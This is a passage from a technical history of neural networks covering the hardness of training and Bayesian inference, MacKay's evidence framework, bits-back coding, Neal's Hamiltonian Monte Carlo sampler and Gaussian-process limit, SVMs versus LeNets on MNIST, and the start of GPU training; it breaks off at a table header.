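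The network is also fixed in advance, and Blum and Rivest gave an example in which changing it makes an intractable training problem easy. If the output unit of their network computes XOR, training is again NP-complete. The output then depends only on whether two weighted sums fall on the same side of their thresholds, which is given by the sign of the product of their differences from those thresholds. Expanding this product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. A single unit that receives all of these can therefore fit the same examples, and linear programming finds its weights efficiently. For 100 inputs, this unit needs about 5,000 weights instead of about 200.

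Adding hidden units can have a similar effect. With one hidden unit per example, a network can fit any consistent set of examples, so the answer to the loading problem is always yes and the weights are easy to construct. Tesauro found in an earlier solo paper, *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning* (1987), that training time on parity with 32 inputs rose as a power of the number of examples and diverged when the set reached a critical size. A larger network should be able to hold more examples before this happens.

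Adding hidden units does not always make training easy. Blum and Rivest also proved hardness for networks with many more hidden units, if the output unit is on only when all the hidden units are on. Someone who chooses the examples after seeing such a network can therefore still make it hard to train. And a network with a unit for each example may be a lookup table, with no useful predictions for new inputs. No theorem of the time showed that a network could be large enough to train easily and still predict well.

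Blum and Rivest's theorem assumes that the network must fit its examples perfectly, which practical training does not require. Judd's 67% result partly answers this objection, but only for his own unusual networks. He also argued that a network that cannot memorise its examples cannot generalise from them.

The three-node theorem did not cover any network trained by backpropagation, which needs a slope to follow, because a threshold unit jumps from off to on and has no useful slope. Blum and Rivest expected the result to extend to smooth units. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, proved it for hidden units whose output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. They also pointed out that no result could cover every smooth unit, because mathematicians had constructed artificial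 ones with which a small network can fit any data. They could only conjecture that the problem was hard for the standard sigmoid, the S-shaped function in most networks of the period. Jiří Šíma proved this in 1996, with a restriction on the output unit.

Judd also looked for easy cases, and showed that some shallow networks, in which each unit interacts with only a few others, can be loaded efficiently. In *Constant-Time Loading of Shallow 1-Dimensional Networks*, he showed that for one such family, the expected loading time does not depend on the network's size if each part of the network has its own processor.

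### Bayesian inference was no cheaper

The leading Bayesian method in artificial intelligence at the time was the belief network, a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Inference means computing the probability of one variable, sometimes given the values of others.

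In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990), Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. His proof also starts from 3SAT. He treats each 3SAT variable as the toss of a fair coin, then adds a variable for each condition and a final one that is true only if all the conditions hold. The probability that the final variable is true equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so it is above zero exactly when a solution exists. An efficient method of exact inference would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently.

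Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation does not help in the worst case. Estimating every probability as 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a smaller fixed margin of error for probabilities that depend on observed evidence, unless P = NP. For algorithms that use random numbers, the proof assumes a closely related conjecture instead. This hardness also depends on special cases, since in 1997 the same two researchers gave an efficient approximation for belief networks with no probabilities very close to zero.

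The theorems thus gave no computational reason to prefer Bayesian methods to neural networks. Both were intractable in the worst case but could be feasible on problems with the right structure.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be. To show that, theorists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Williams's *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* defines it as the claim that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$.

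In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. The model's algorithm solves 3SAT in time that grows roughly as $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026). This still grows faster than any power of $n$, so P may well differ from NP, and the theorems of Judd, Blum and Rivest, Cooper, and Dagum and Luby are still valid.

Some later and more precise bounds lose their support:

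- Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, used the hypothesis to argue that known brute-force methods for training two-layer networks were close to the best possible.
- Surbhi Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, based some of their bounds on a stronger version, which falls too. Their proof that fitting even one unit as closely as possible is NP-hard does not need it.
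- Johan Kwisthout and colleagues (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, used the hypothesis to show that exact inference is efficient only on belief networks with a nearly tree-like structure.

Slightly weaker versions of these bounds may still hold under a weaker assumption. For a million variables, $\sqrt{\log n}$ is just under four, so the new algorithm divides the exponent by only about four, ignoring constants. The algorithm also does not provide a fast way to train networks, because expressing a training problem as 3SAT can require far more variables than the network has weights.

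### How much the arguments mattered

In the 1990s, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied the earlier dispute over perceptrons. Many researchers had taken Minsky and Papert's proofs to show that neural networks had no future. Olazaran argued that the proofs were open to other interpretations, and that this one prevailed because symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules, had gained its own institutions, funding and authority. Papert's recollections partly support this account. He admitted to some hostility towards the perceptron work and to concern about the funding it absorbed, but he wrote that more than half of his book with Minsky was about what perceptrons could do, and that researchers had wrongly read it as a verdict on all networks.

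The later theorems fit Olazaran's account fairly well. Two hardness proofs for belief networks had been published by 1993, but the networks still spread through medical diagnosis and other applications during the 1990s. Cooper had concluded from his own theorem that researchers should stop looking for one efficient algorithm for every case and work on special cases, average cases and approximations.

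## 1987 to 1997: The first Bayesian accounts of neural networks

Between 1987 and 1997, researchers connected neural networks to Bayes' rule in two ways. Some proved that the outputs of an ordinary classifier estimate probabilities, which required no change to how networks were trained. Others treated the weights themselves as uncertain and looked for approximations to their posterior that were feasible to compute. This was much harder, and their methods differed mainly in how much computing they took and how much of the posterior they captured.

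### Classifier outputs as probabilities

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as images into digits. It usually has one output per class, and training pushes the correct class's output towards one and the others towards zero. Suppose that of all the images that look exactly like a certain smudged digit, a share $p$ are sevens. If the network's output for "seven" is $y$, its expected squared error on such images is

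$$p(1-y)^2 + (1-p)y^2 = (y-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the network, so the error is lowest when $y = p$. The log loss, which researchers of the time called cross-entropy, has its minimum at the same point. Its expected value is $-p\log y - (1-p)\log(1-y)$, whose slope, $(y-p)/(y(1-y))$, is zero only at $y = p$.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved this for any number of classes. They traced the two-class version to a 1973 textbook and cited seven derivations published since 1989, but they found that practitioners still misunderstood the result. Many took an output near 0.5 as a sign that the network needed more training, when it might only mean that the two classes overlap.

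The proof assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and training that finds the minimum. To see how much these assumptions matter, Richard and Lippmann built two problems with a single input and known probabilities. With 4,000 examples per class and 24 hidden units, a network trained by backpropagation came close to the true probabilities. It did worst where examples were rare, since errors there hardly affect the loss. Accuracy fell with 1,000 examples per class, and also with only 12 or 4 hidden units. Accuracy was also fairly sensitive to the learning rate.

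The result is useful in practice because Bayes' rule can correct the outputs when a class is more common in training than in real life. Suppose half of the training cases for a medical network had a disease that affects 1% of the people it will screen, and the network outputs a 0.9 probability of disease for a new patient. Dividing each class's output by its share of the training data and multiplying by its true share gives 0.018 for disease and 0.198 for no disease. Rescaling these to sum to one gives a probability of disease of only about 8%. A similar correction greatly reduced word errors in speech recognition.

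None of this makes the learning Bayesian, because there is no prior or posterior over the weights. The hypotheses here are the classes, and the probabilities are frequencies in the world. A small data set shows the difference. Suppose a certain input occurs three times in training and is a seven each time. The output that minimises the training loss is 1, but a Bayesian who began by considering every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely would say 0.8. The two answers converge as examples accumulate, so the theorem is least useful when examples are few, which is when a prior matters most. The theorem also holds for any sufficiently flexible formula fitted with these losses, and Richard and Lippmann demonstrated it with polynomials as well as networks.

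### MacKay's evidence framework

By the late 1980s researchers often trained networks with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It improved predictions on new data, and they usually set its strength by trial and error. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (1991), and in longer papers the next year, gave the penalty a Bayesian meaning. With weight decay, training minimises

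$$M(w) = \beta E_D(w) + \alpha E_W(w)$$

where $E_D$ is half the sum of squared errors, $E_W$ is half the sum of squared weights, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their relative importance. The quantity $e^{-M}$ is the product of $e^{-\beta E_D}$ and $e^{-\alpha E_W}$. Up to constants, the first factor is the likelihood of the data if the outputs carry Gaussian noise with variance $1/\beta$. The second is a prior that gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$. So the weights that minimise the penalised loss are also the most probable weights under the posterior.

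Ordinary training with weight decay therefore already looks for a peak of a posterior. But the peak alone gives no idea of how far the weights could move before the fit got noticeably worse. MacKay estimated this from the curvature of $M$ at the trained weights $\hat{w}$. He calculated the matrix $A$ of second derivatives, which records how quickly the slope for each weight changes as any other weight changes, and replaced the posterior with a Gaussian distribution of the same curvature. The integral for the marginal likelihood then has a simple solution:

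$$P(D \mid M) \approx P(D \mid \hat{w}, M) \times P(\hat{w} \mid M)\,(2\pi)^{k/2}(\det A)^{-1/2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of weights. The first factor measures how well the best weights fit the data. The rest is the Occam factor, roughly the fraction of the weight settings allowed by the prior that remain plausible after seeing the data. If the prior allows a weight to lie anywhere in a range of 10 and the data narrow it to a range of 0.1, its Occam factor is 0.01. Adding that weight raises the evidence only if it increases the first factor more than a hundredfold.

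With the Gaussian prior and noise written out, the formula is

$$\log P(D \mid \alpha,\beta,M) \approx -\beta E_D - \alpha E_W - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det A + \tfrac{k}{2}\log\alpha + \tfrac{N}{2}\log\frac{\beta}{2\pi}$$

where $N$ is the number of target values in the training data, and $E_D$ and $E_W$ take their values at $\hat{w}$. MacKay used this to choose the strength of weight decay as well as the network. The evidence is highest when $\alpha$ equals $\gamma$ divided by the sum of the squared weights. The number $\gamma$ is the effective number of weights that the data determine:

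$$\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the data constrain one direction in the space of weights. A direction adds almost one to $\gamma$ if the data constrain it much more tightly than the prior does, and almost nothing if the data barely constrain it. The procedure alternates between training the network and updating $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It doesn't require setting data aside to tune the penalty, which helps when there are few examples.

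MacKay tested the method on a simulated robot arm, where the network predicts the position of the hand from the angles of two joints. He trained networks of different sizes from different starting points on 200 noisy examples, then checked on 200 more whether those with higher evidence made smaller errors. With a single $\alpha$ for all the weights, the evidence was a poor guide to test error, and he concluded that the prior was wrong. If the inputs are measured in centimetres instead of metres, the same function needs input weights a hundred times smaller, so with a single $\alpha$ its prior probability depends on the units. When he gave the input weights, the hidden units' biases and the output weights a separate $\alpha$ each, the evidence rose and became a good guide to test error.

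MacKay regarded the mismatch as useful because it revealed a bad assumption that he could not have found from test errors alone. A sceptic could reply that he needed the test errors to notice the mismatch, so the evidence was not a sufficient guide. Both points hold, because the evidence is a fair way to compare models only if each has a sensible prior.

The framework also gave error bars for predictions. The variance of a prediction is approximately $1/\beta + g^{\top}A^{-1}g$, where $g$ lists how much the output changes with each weight. The first term is noise in the data, and the second is uncertainty about the weights, which usually grows for inputs unlike those in training. MacKay later gave each input its own $\alpha$, so that the method could learn which inputs were irrelevant and shrink their weights towards zero. He used this version to win, by a wide margin, a 1993 competition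 to predict the energy use of buildings.

The main computational burden was the matrix $A$. For a network with $k$ weights, it has $k^2$ entries, and finding its determinant takes about $k^3/3$ FLOPs. Both numbers are small for a robot-arm network with 16 hidden units and 82 weights. For NETtalk's 13,826 weights, the matrix would have 191 million entries and take up about 760 megabytes at four bytes each, far more than a workstation of the time could hold. Finding the determinant would take 880 billion FLOPs, or about a day at ten million per second.

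The Gaussian approximation was also doubtful. In many networks, swapping two hidden units, or reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of one, leaves the outputs unchanged. With eight hidden units, this gives about ten million identical peaks. MacKay could account for these by multiplying by their number, but other peaks correspond to different solutions. Even around one peak, a Gaussian may fit badly when the network is large relative to the data.

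### Charging for weights by the bit

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), approached the problem through data compression. They imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights and then its errors, and the receiver uses both to reconstruct the correct outputs. The best network makes the total message shortest.

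Precise weights take many bits to send, so a network is cheaper if some of its weights can be vague. Hinton and van Camp therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution $Q$, with its own mean and variance, and trained both numbers. The sender picks an exact value at random from $Q$ and encodes it using a prior $P$ that both sides know. This looks expensive, but the receiver can later run the same training procedure, recover $Q$ and work out which random bits the sender used to pick the value. Those bits could have carried another message, so they count as a refund. The net cost of a weight is

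$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \int Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\,dw$$

If $Q$ equals the prior, encoding the weight takes no bits. If $Q$ has the same mean but a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, it takes 2.6 bits, and each further tenfold reduction in standard deviation adds about 3.3 bits.

Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Chris Wallace with introducing the refund argument in 1990, and explain how it connects to Bayesian inference. The total cost $F$, which is the expected cost of the errors plus the cost of the weights, satisfies

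$$F = -\log P(D) + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,P(w \mid D)\big)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ is the exact posterior. So shortening the message brings $Q$ closer to the posterior, and $-F$ is a lower bound on the log evidence. Methods that fit a simple distribution to a posterior in this way are called variational.

For 521 weights, this approach needs 1,042 numbers because it assumes that the weights vary independently, while MacKay's matrix has about 136,000 distinct entries. MacKay told Hinton and van Camp that weights trained by ordinary backpropagation had significant correlations. They replied that their own training would discourage correlations because their cost function penalizes them too heavily, but they had not yet confirmed this.

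Adding noise to the weights also allowed backpropagation to train networks with one layer of threshold units, the kind in Blum and Rivest's theorem. With noisy weights, a threshold unit's probability of switching on changes smoothly, so backpropagation can compute a gradient. Training was still not guaranteed to find the best fit.

Hinton and van Camp used the method to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. They deliberately trained on only 105 molecules, each with 128 measurements, and tested on 420. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1 in the table.

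| Method | Relative error on test data |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on training data | 0.317 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on test data | 0.291 |
| Linear regression, penalty tuned on test data | 0.291 |
| Network with noisy weights | 0.286 |

The noisy network performed best without any tuning on the test data, but it only slightly beat a penalised linear fit. The comparison used a single task, and the network was the one with the lowest total cost from five runs.

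A worse problem was that the shortest message came from a network that had learned nothing. Its weights were all equal, apart from the output bias, and its error was about 1. To avoid this solution, Hinton and van Camp began training by counting only 5% of the message length for the weights, and raised that share gradually. They called the problem "a serious embarrassment" for either the principle or their way of describing weights. It is at least plausible that their way of describing weights was at fault, because $F$ exceeds the true message length whenever the posterior is not a set of independent Gaussians, and the excess may be larger for useful networks than for useless ones.

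Their exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Variational methods remained limited to a few simple architectures until 2011, according to *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, which introduced a version that estimates the gradients from random samples.

### Neal's sampler

Radford Neal, then a doctoral student at Toronto, avoided assumptions about the posterior's shape by sampling from it. The simplest MCMC method proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts or rejects it according to the change in $M$. Because each step goes in a random direction, it takes about a million steps to travel a distance of 1,000 step lengths.

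Neal, in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (1992), used a technique that physicists had published in 1987, now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is $M(w)$. The ball has a momentum $r$, and its total energy is $H = M(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}|r|^2$. Each round has three stages:

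1. Draw a random momentum from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Follow the ball for many small steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each step changes the momentum by $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla M(w)$, moves the weights by $\varepsilon r$, and changes the momentum again by $-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla M(w)$ at the new position.
3. Accept the final position with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ is the change in total energy. Otherwise keep the old weights.

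If the steps were perfectly accurate, the energy would stay constant and every move would be accepted. The third stage corrects for the error that finite steps introduce, so the samples still come from the exact posterior in the long run. Because the ball keeps its momentum, it can cross a long valley in one trajectory. Backpropagation computes the gradient $\nabla M$, so the method uses the same basic calculation as ordinary training.

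Neal averaged the outputs of the sampled networks to make predictions, which approach the exact posterior predictive as the run gets longer. On MacKay's robot arm problem, the network with the highest evidence had a total squared error of 1.146 over the 200 test cases, and Neal's sampler had 1.094. Noise alone should account for about 1.0, so the sampler removed roughly a third of the avoidable error. That is a real gain, but the two errors are close enough to suggest that the Gaussian approximation was decent on a problem this small.

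The sampler needs a full pass through the training data for each small step, so 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps take 100,000 passes. For the 82-weight robot-arm network with 200 examples, this is about as much computation as NETtalk's ten passes, or 17 hours on the VAX minicomputer. For NETtalk itself, 100,000 passes would have taken the VAX over 19 years. IBM's GF11 could have made them in about five hours. It changed the weights only once per pass, but that would not have mattered because the sampler needs the gradient over all the data anyway. But few researchers had such a machine, and a run that long might still miss some of the posterior's peaks. Researchers did not sample at anything close to full scale for modern networks until the 2020s.

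### Infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes

A Bayesian also needs to know what a prior over weights implies about functions, since individual weights mean little by themselves. In 1994 Neal answered this for a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units. Its output is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,h(x;u_j)$$

where $u_j$ are the weights into hidden unit $j$, $h$ is the unit's output, $v_j$ is its output weight and $b$ is a bias. Suppose the prior draws the $u_j$ independently from one distribution and each $v_j$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_v^2/H$. Dividing by $H$ keeps the total from growing as units are added.

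For any input, $f(x)$ is then a sum of many small, independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows. The same argument applies jointly to the outputs at any finite set of inputs, and this is the definition of a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, and the covariance between two outputs is

$$K(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[h(x;u)\,h(x';u)\big]$$

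where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias. Two inputs have strongly related outputs if random hidden units tend to respond to them alike. Depending on the hidden units and the prior for $u$, the resulting functions may be smooth or as jagged as the path of a diffusing particle.

For a Gaussian process, no sampling over weights is necessary. With training outputs $y$, noise variance $\sigma^2$, the matrix $K$ of covariances between training inputs, and the vector $k_*$ of covariances with a new input, the average prediction is

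$$k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$$

The computation needed for exact prediction grows as the cube of the number of examples, whatever the width of the network. For 200 examples it takes a few million FLOPs, which a workstation of the period could do in less than a second. Exact Bayesian prediction for an infinite network therefore took less computation than approximate prediction for a small one, at least on small data sets, and Gaussian processes soon became competitors to neural networks.

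Neal concluded that, with a suitable prior, computing time is the only reason to limit a network's size, even when there are few data. This seems to conflict with MacKay's conclusion, because MacKay's Occam factor appears to penalise every extra weight. With Neal's scaling, however, adding units to an already wide network hardly changes how thinly the prior spreads over possible data. The extra units therefore add almost no penalty, and even a model with infinitely many weights can have good evidence.

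The theorem concerns a Bayesian who starts from this prior and conditions on the data. It does not show that gradient descent on a wide network produces the same predictions.

### What the infinite network cannot learn

In Neal's limit, the hidden units do not learn features, although many researchers valued networks for their ability to do so. A feature is a useful intermediate property, such as an edge in an image. With 10,000 hidden units, each contributes on average a ten-thousandth of the output's variance. The data constrain the sum of the contributions but carry almost no information about any one unit, so its posterior stays close to its prior. The covariance $K$, which determines how the model generalises, is fixed before the model is given any data.

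When a small network has several outputs, they share hidden units, so evidence that one output changes sharply at some input makes it more likely that another changes sharply there too. In the infinite network, the outputs are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, which makes them independent, so learning one task no longer helps with another.

MacKay raised the issue in a 1997 tutorial on whether Gaussian processes could replace neural networks. He recalled that enthusiasts in 1987 had expected networks to discover patterns in data. Gaussian processes only smooth data, so he asked whether the field had "thrown the baby out with the bath water". Smoothing did very well on the robot arm task, at least, where a Gaussian process had a test error of 1.126, between those of MacKay's network and Neal's sampler.

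He answered that researchers had both oversold networks and underestimated smoothing. He thought smoothing was enough for many practical problems, but that Gaussian processes would not solve the problem of discovering features. He suspected that ordinary multilayer networks might not solve it either. A Gaussian process can adapt a little, for instance by learning from the data which inputs to ignore, but only in ways that someone has chosen in advance.

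The loss of features results from this particular prior and the infinite width, and Bayesian inference requires neither. A finite network can learn features under an exact posterior. Neal also studied heavy-tailed priors, under which a few hidden units keep large output weights however wide the network becomes. The limit is then no longer a Gaussian process, and individual units can still matter. But the simple formula for predictions no longer applies, so anyone using such a network had to go back to sampling.

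## 1992 to 2012: Kernel methods displace networks, and graphics processors bring them back

During the 1990s most machine-learning researchers gave up neural networks for kernel methods, which turn learning into an optimisation problem with a single best answer. The most popular was the support vector machine (SVM). Networks returned between 2009 and 2012, when researchers began training much larger ones on graphics processors, the chips that draw images for video games.

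### How a support vector machine works

An SVM sorts inputs into two classes. In its simplest form it draws a flat boundary between them, as a single threshold unit does. Many boundaries may separate the same examples, and the SVM takes the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example on either side. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published the method in 1992, and Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended it in 1995 to data that no boundary separates perfectly. With labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, their version solves

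$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}|w|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

The margin is $1/|w|$ wide on each side, so small weights mean a wide margin. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far an example falls short of the margin, and $C$ sets the penalty for these shortfalls.

Flat boundaries are too simple for most tasks. Blum and Rivest had already pointed to a remedy, which is to give a linear unit products of the inputs as well as the inputs themselves. But an image of 400 pixels has about a billion products of four pixels. The SVM never has to compute them, because its solution depends on the examples only through their dot products, and a function called a kernel gives those directly. For products of pairs of two inputs,

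$$(x\cdot x')^2 = x_1^2x_1'^2 + 2x_1x_2\,x_1'x_2' + x_2^2x_2'^2$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of the list $(x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$ with the same list for $x'$. For products of four pixels, the computer takes the dot product of the two original images and raises it to the fourth power. The predicted class of a new input is the sign of

$$\sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x) + b$$

where $K$ is the kernel and the $\alpha_i$ come from the optimisation. Many of them are usually zero. The examples with a positive $\alpha_i$ are the support vectors, and only they affect the boundary.

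Training an SVM is a convex optimisation problem, so there are no false minima for training to get stuck in. Two researchers with the same data and settings get the same classifier, and they have little to tune beyond $C$ and the kernel. The SVM's average error rate on new data is also at most the average share of training examples that are support vectors, because removing any other example leaves the boundary unchanged, and so the SVM would have classified that example correctly without training on it.

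This guarantee can be very loose. Bell Laboratories trained an SVM on 60,000 handwritten digits, and it kept about 25,000 of them. The guaranteed limit on its error rate was therefore roughly 42%, while its actual error rate was 1.1%.

An SVM's formula has the same form as the average prediction of a Gaussian process, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Both methods use a measure of similarity chosen in advance, so neither learns features. But an SVM is not a Bayesian method, since it has no prior or posterior and outputs a class instead of a probability.

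### Handwritten digits at Bell Laboratories

The best early comparison came from a laboratory that employed leading supporters of both networks and SVMs. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, including Vapnik and Cortes, tested both methods and other classifiers in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995). They used MNIST, a collection of digits written by census workers and high-school students. Its training times are for a Sparc 10 workstation.

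| Method | Test error | Training | Time to recognise a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 8.4% | 0.5 days | 0.001 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.4% | none | 1 s |
| LeNet 1 | 1.7% | 3 days | 0.015 s |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.6% | 7 days | 0.1 s |
| SVM | 1.1% | 10 days | 2 s |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 s |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 s |
| Three LeNet 4 networks combined | 0.7% | 35 days | about 0.05 s |

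The LeNets are convolutional networks. Each unit in their early layers receives only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights, so a stroke detector useful in one corner works everywhere. This design built some assumptions about images into the networks before training. The SVM had no such assumptions built in, and would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. LeCun and colleagues called the SVM's accuracy "most remarkable" for that reason.

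The SVM was only two or three times faster to train than the best networks, and it took about 50 times as long as LeNet-5 to recognise a digit. LeNet-5 had an advantage in this comparison because its training set included artificially distorted digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) reported that Bernhard Schölkopf had reduced the error rate of a modified SVM to 0.8%, the same as LeNet-5's. Dennis DeCoste and Schölkopf reached 0.56% in 2002. On digits, the two approaches were about equally accurate, and neither had a clear advantage in computing time.

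The network with one hidden layer had about 123,000 weights and only 60,000 training images, and LeCun and colleagues called its low test error "somewhat of a mystery". They conjectured that training begins with small weights, which make the network almost linear, and that its flexibility increases only as the weights grow. LeCun added in 1998 that the random fluctuations of SGD may favour broad minima, where many nearby settings fit about equally well. A broad minimum also has a large Occam factor in MacKay's approximation, so this was an early suggestion that ordinary training might tend towards solutions a Bayesian would prefer. Neither conjecture came with a decisive test.

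### A Bayesian win with a few hundred examples

Bayesian neural networks could beat SVMs when data were scarce. In a contest for the 2003 NIPS machine-learning conference, 78 research groups competed on five classification tasks, including drug discovery and cancer detection. The tasks had between 500 and 100,000 input variables, but only 100 to 6,000 training examples. Many of the variables were noise that the organisers had added, and part of the challenge was to work out which ones mattered.

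Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won. They first reduced each task to at most a few hundred variables, using simple statistical tests or a standard method of compressing correlated variables. They then trained networks by MCMC, using a prior like MacKay's to learn from the data how relevant each input is. Their winning entry combined these networks with Dirichlet diffusion trees, a Bayesian method Neal had invented for grouping similar examples.

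Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, reported that the winning entry in the first round had an average error rate of 6.84%, with both classes weighted equally. The best entry from another team in their list of top scores had 9.07%. In the second round, which had more labelled examples, the gap was smaller, at 6.48% against 7.78%. In both rounds, Neal's two best entries labelled as Bayesian networks alone, one of which used less than 5% of the variables, also beat every other team's listed entries, so the trees do not account for the whole advantage.

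Kernel methods were still the most popular choice. Of the 19 top-ranking entrants that Guyon and colleagues surveyed, 12 used them. The contest doesn't prove that kernel methods were inferior, because groups with the same kind of SVM got significantly different results depending on their settings. Neal's skill may have mattered as much as his method. The foreword to *Feature Extraction* (2006), the book that Guyon, Gunn and colleagues edited about the contest, included a joke that fans of Bayesian networks were gloating while fans of SVMs demanded a rematch.

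The win did little to revive networks. Long MCMC runs were feasible with a few hundred examples but not with millions of images.

### How far cost explains the eclipse

In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said that SVMs had taken over because they required less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. He attributed backpropagation's decline to slow computers, small datasets and badly chosen initial weights. The popular explanation was that it could not make good use of several hidden layers.

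Networks with several layers were hard to train because backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each layer by the weights and by the slope of the unit's function. The common S-shaped function from 0 to 1 has a slope of at most ¼, so five layers reduce the signal by a factor of at least 1,024 unless the weights compensate. Small initial weights shrink the signal further, and the early layers hardly learn. A faster computer helps a little because it can take more training steps, but better initial weights or a different function help much more.

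Researchers had another reason to abandon neural networks when datasets were small. With 500 examples, an SVM needs a table of only 250,000 kernel values, and a workstation could find the best boundary in seconds or minutes. A workstation could also train an ordinary network of suitable size on such data, but the result depended on the random starting point, the learning rate and when the researcher stopped training. Computing time is therefore a poor explanation for why people preferred SVMs on small problems. In the same lecture, Hinton recommended SVMs or Gaussian processes for data with few dimensions and much noise. He added that Bayesian neural networks, unlike ordinary ones, could handle such data well.

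Taste also mattered. By 2007 LeCun was giving a talk called "Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?", aimed at colleagues who distrusted any method without a guaranteed optimum. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, published in Understanding AI, describes SVMs as "mathematically elegant" and recounts how its author came away from a 2008 Princeton lecture with the impression that networks were a backwater.

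Even inside Bell Laboratories, people disagreed about whether networks needed a theory. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who led the group that built the LeNets, bet Vapnik that by 2000 researchers would have a theoretical explanation of why large networks trained by backpropagation worked well. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would still use networks like those of 1995. Both lost, because researchers had no such explanation by 2000 and people were still using such networks in 2005.

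A lack of computing power is a better explanation of why networks failed to pull ahead. Their main advantage was learning features from complicated data such as photographs and speech, which required more computing power than almost anyone had. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1995 that five years earlier a network like LeNet 5 would have taken several months to train, and that nobody had even considered one. LeCun later told Communications of the ACM that multilayer training works well "when you have very fast machines and very large datasets", which researchers had only recently obtained.

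### From video games to deep networks

A graphics processor has hundreds of simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. This design suits drawing a scene, which repeats the same calculations for millions of pixels, and it also suits multiplying a layer's inputs by its weights. The chips were cheap because gamers bought them in large numbers.

In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a network for finding text in images about 20 times as fast on a graphics card as on an ordinary processor. The first speed-ups in training were smaller. Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard reported a threefold speed-up in 2005 for a network with one hidden layer, and Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Simard reported about a fourfold speed-up in 2006 for convolutional networks. Programmers at the time had to write their arithmetic as drawing operations. In late 2006 Nvidia announced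 CUDA, a system for general programming on its cards, which made this unnecessary.

The same year, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to find better initial weights for a deep network. They trained the network one layer at a time without labels, treating each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has no connections between units in the same layer. A whole layer can therefore update at once, and brief sampling replaces the long settling process that the 1985 Boltzmann machine needed. Backpropagation could then start from the resulting weights. Training large networks this way still took days or weeks.

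Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, moved this training to an Nvidia GTX 280 card with 240 cores. Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card could waste much of the time, so they kept the weights on the card permanently and transferred examples in large batches. They measured how long one layer took to process a million examples:

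| Weights in the layer | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
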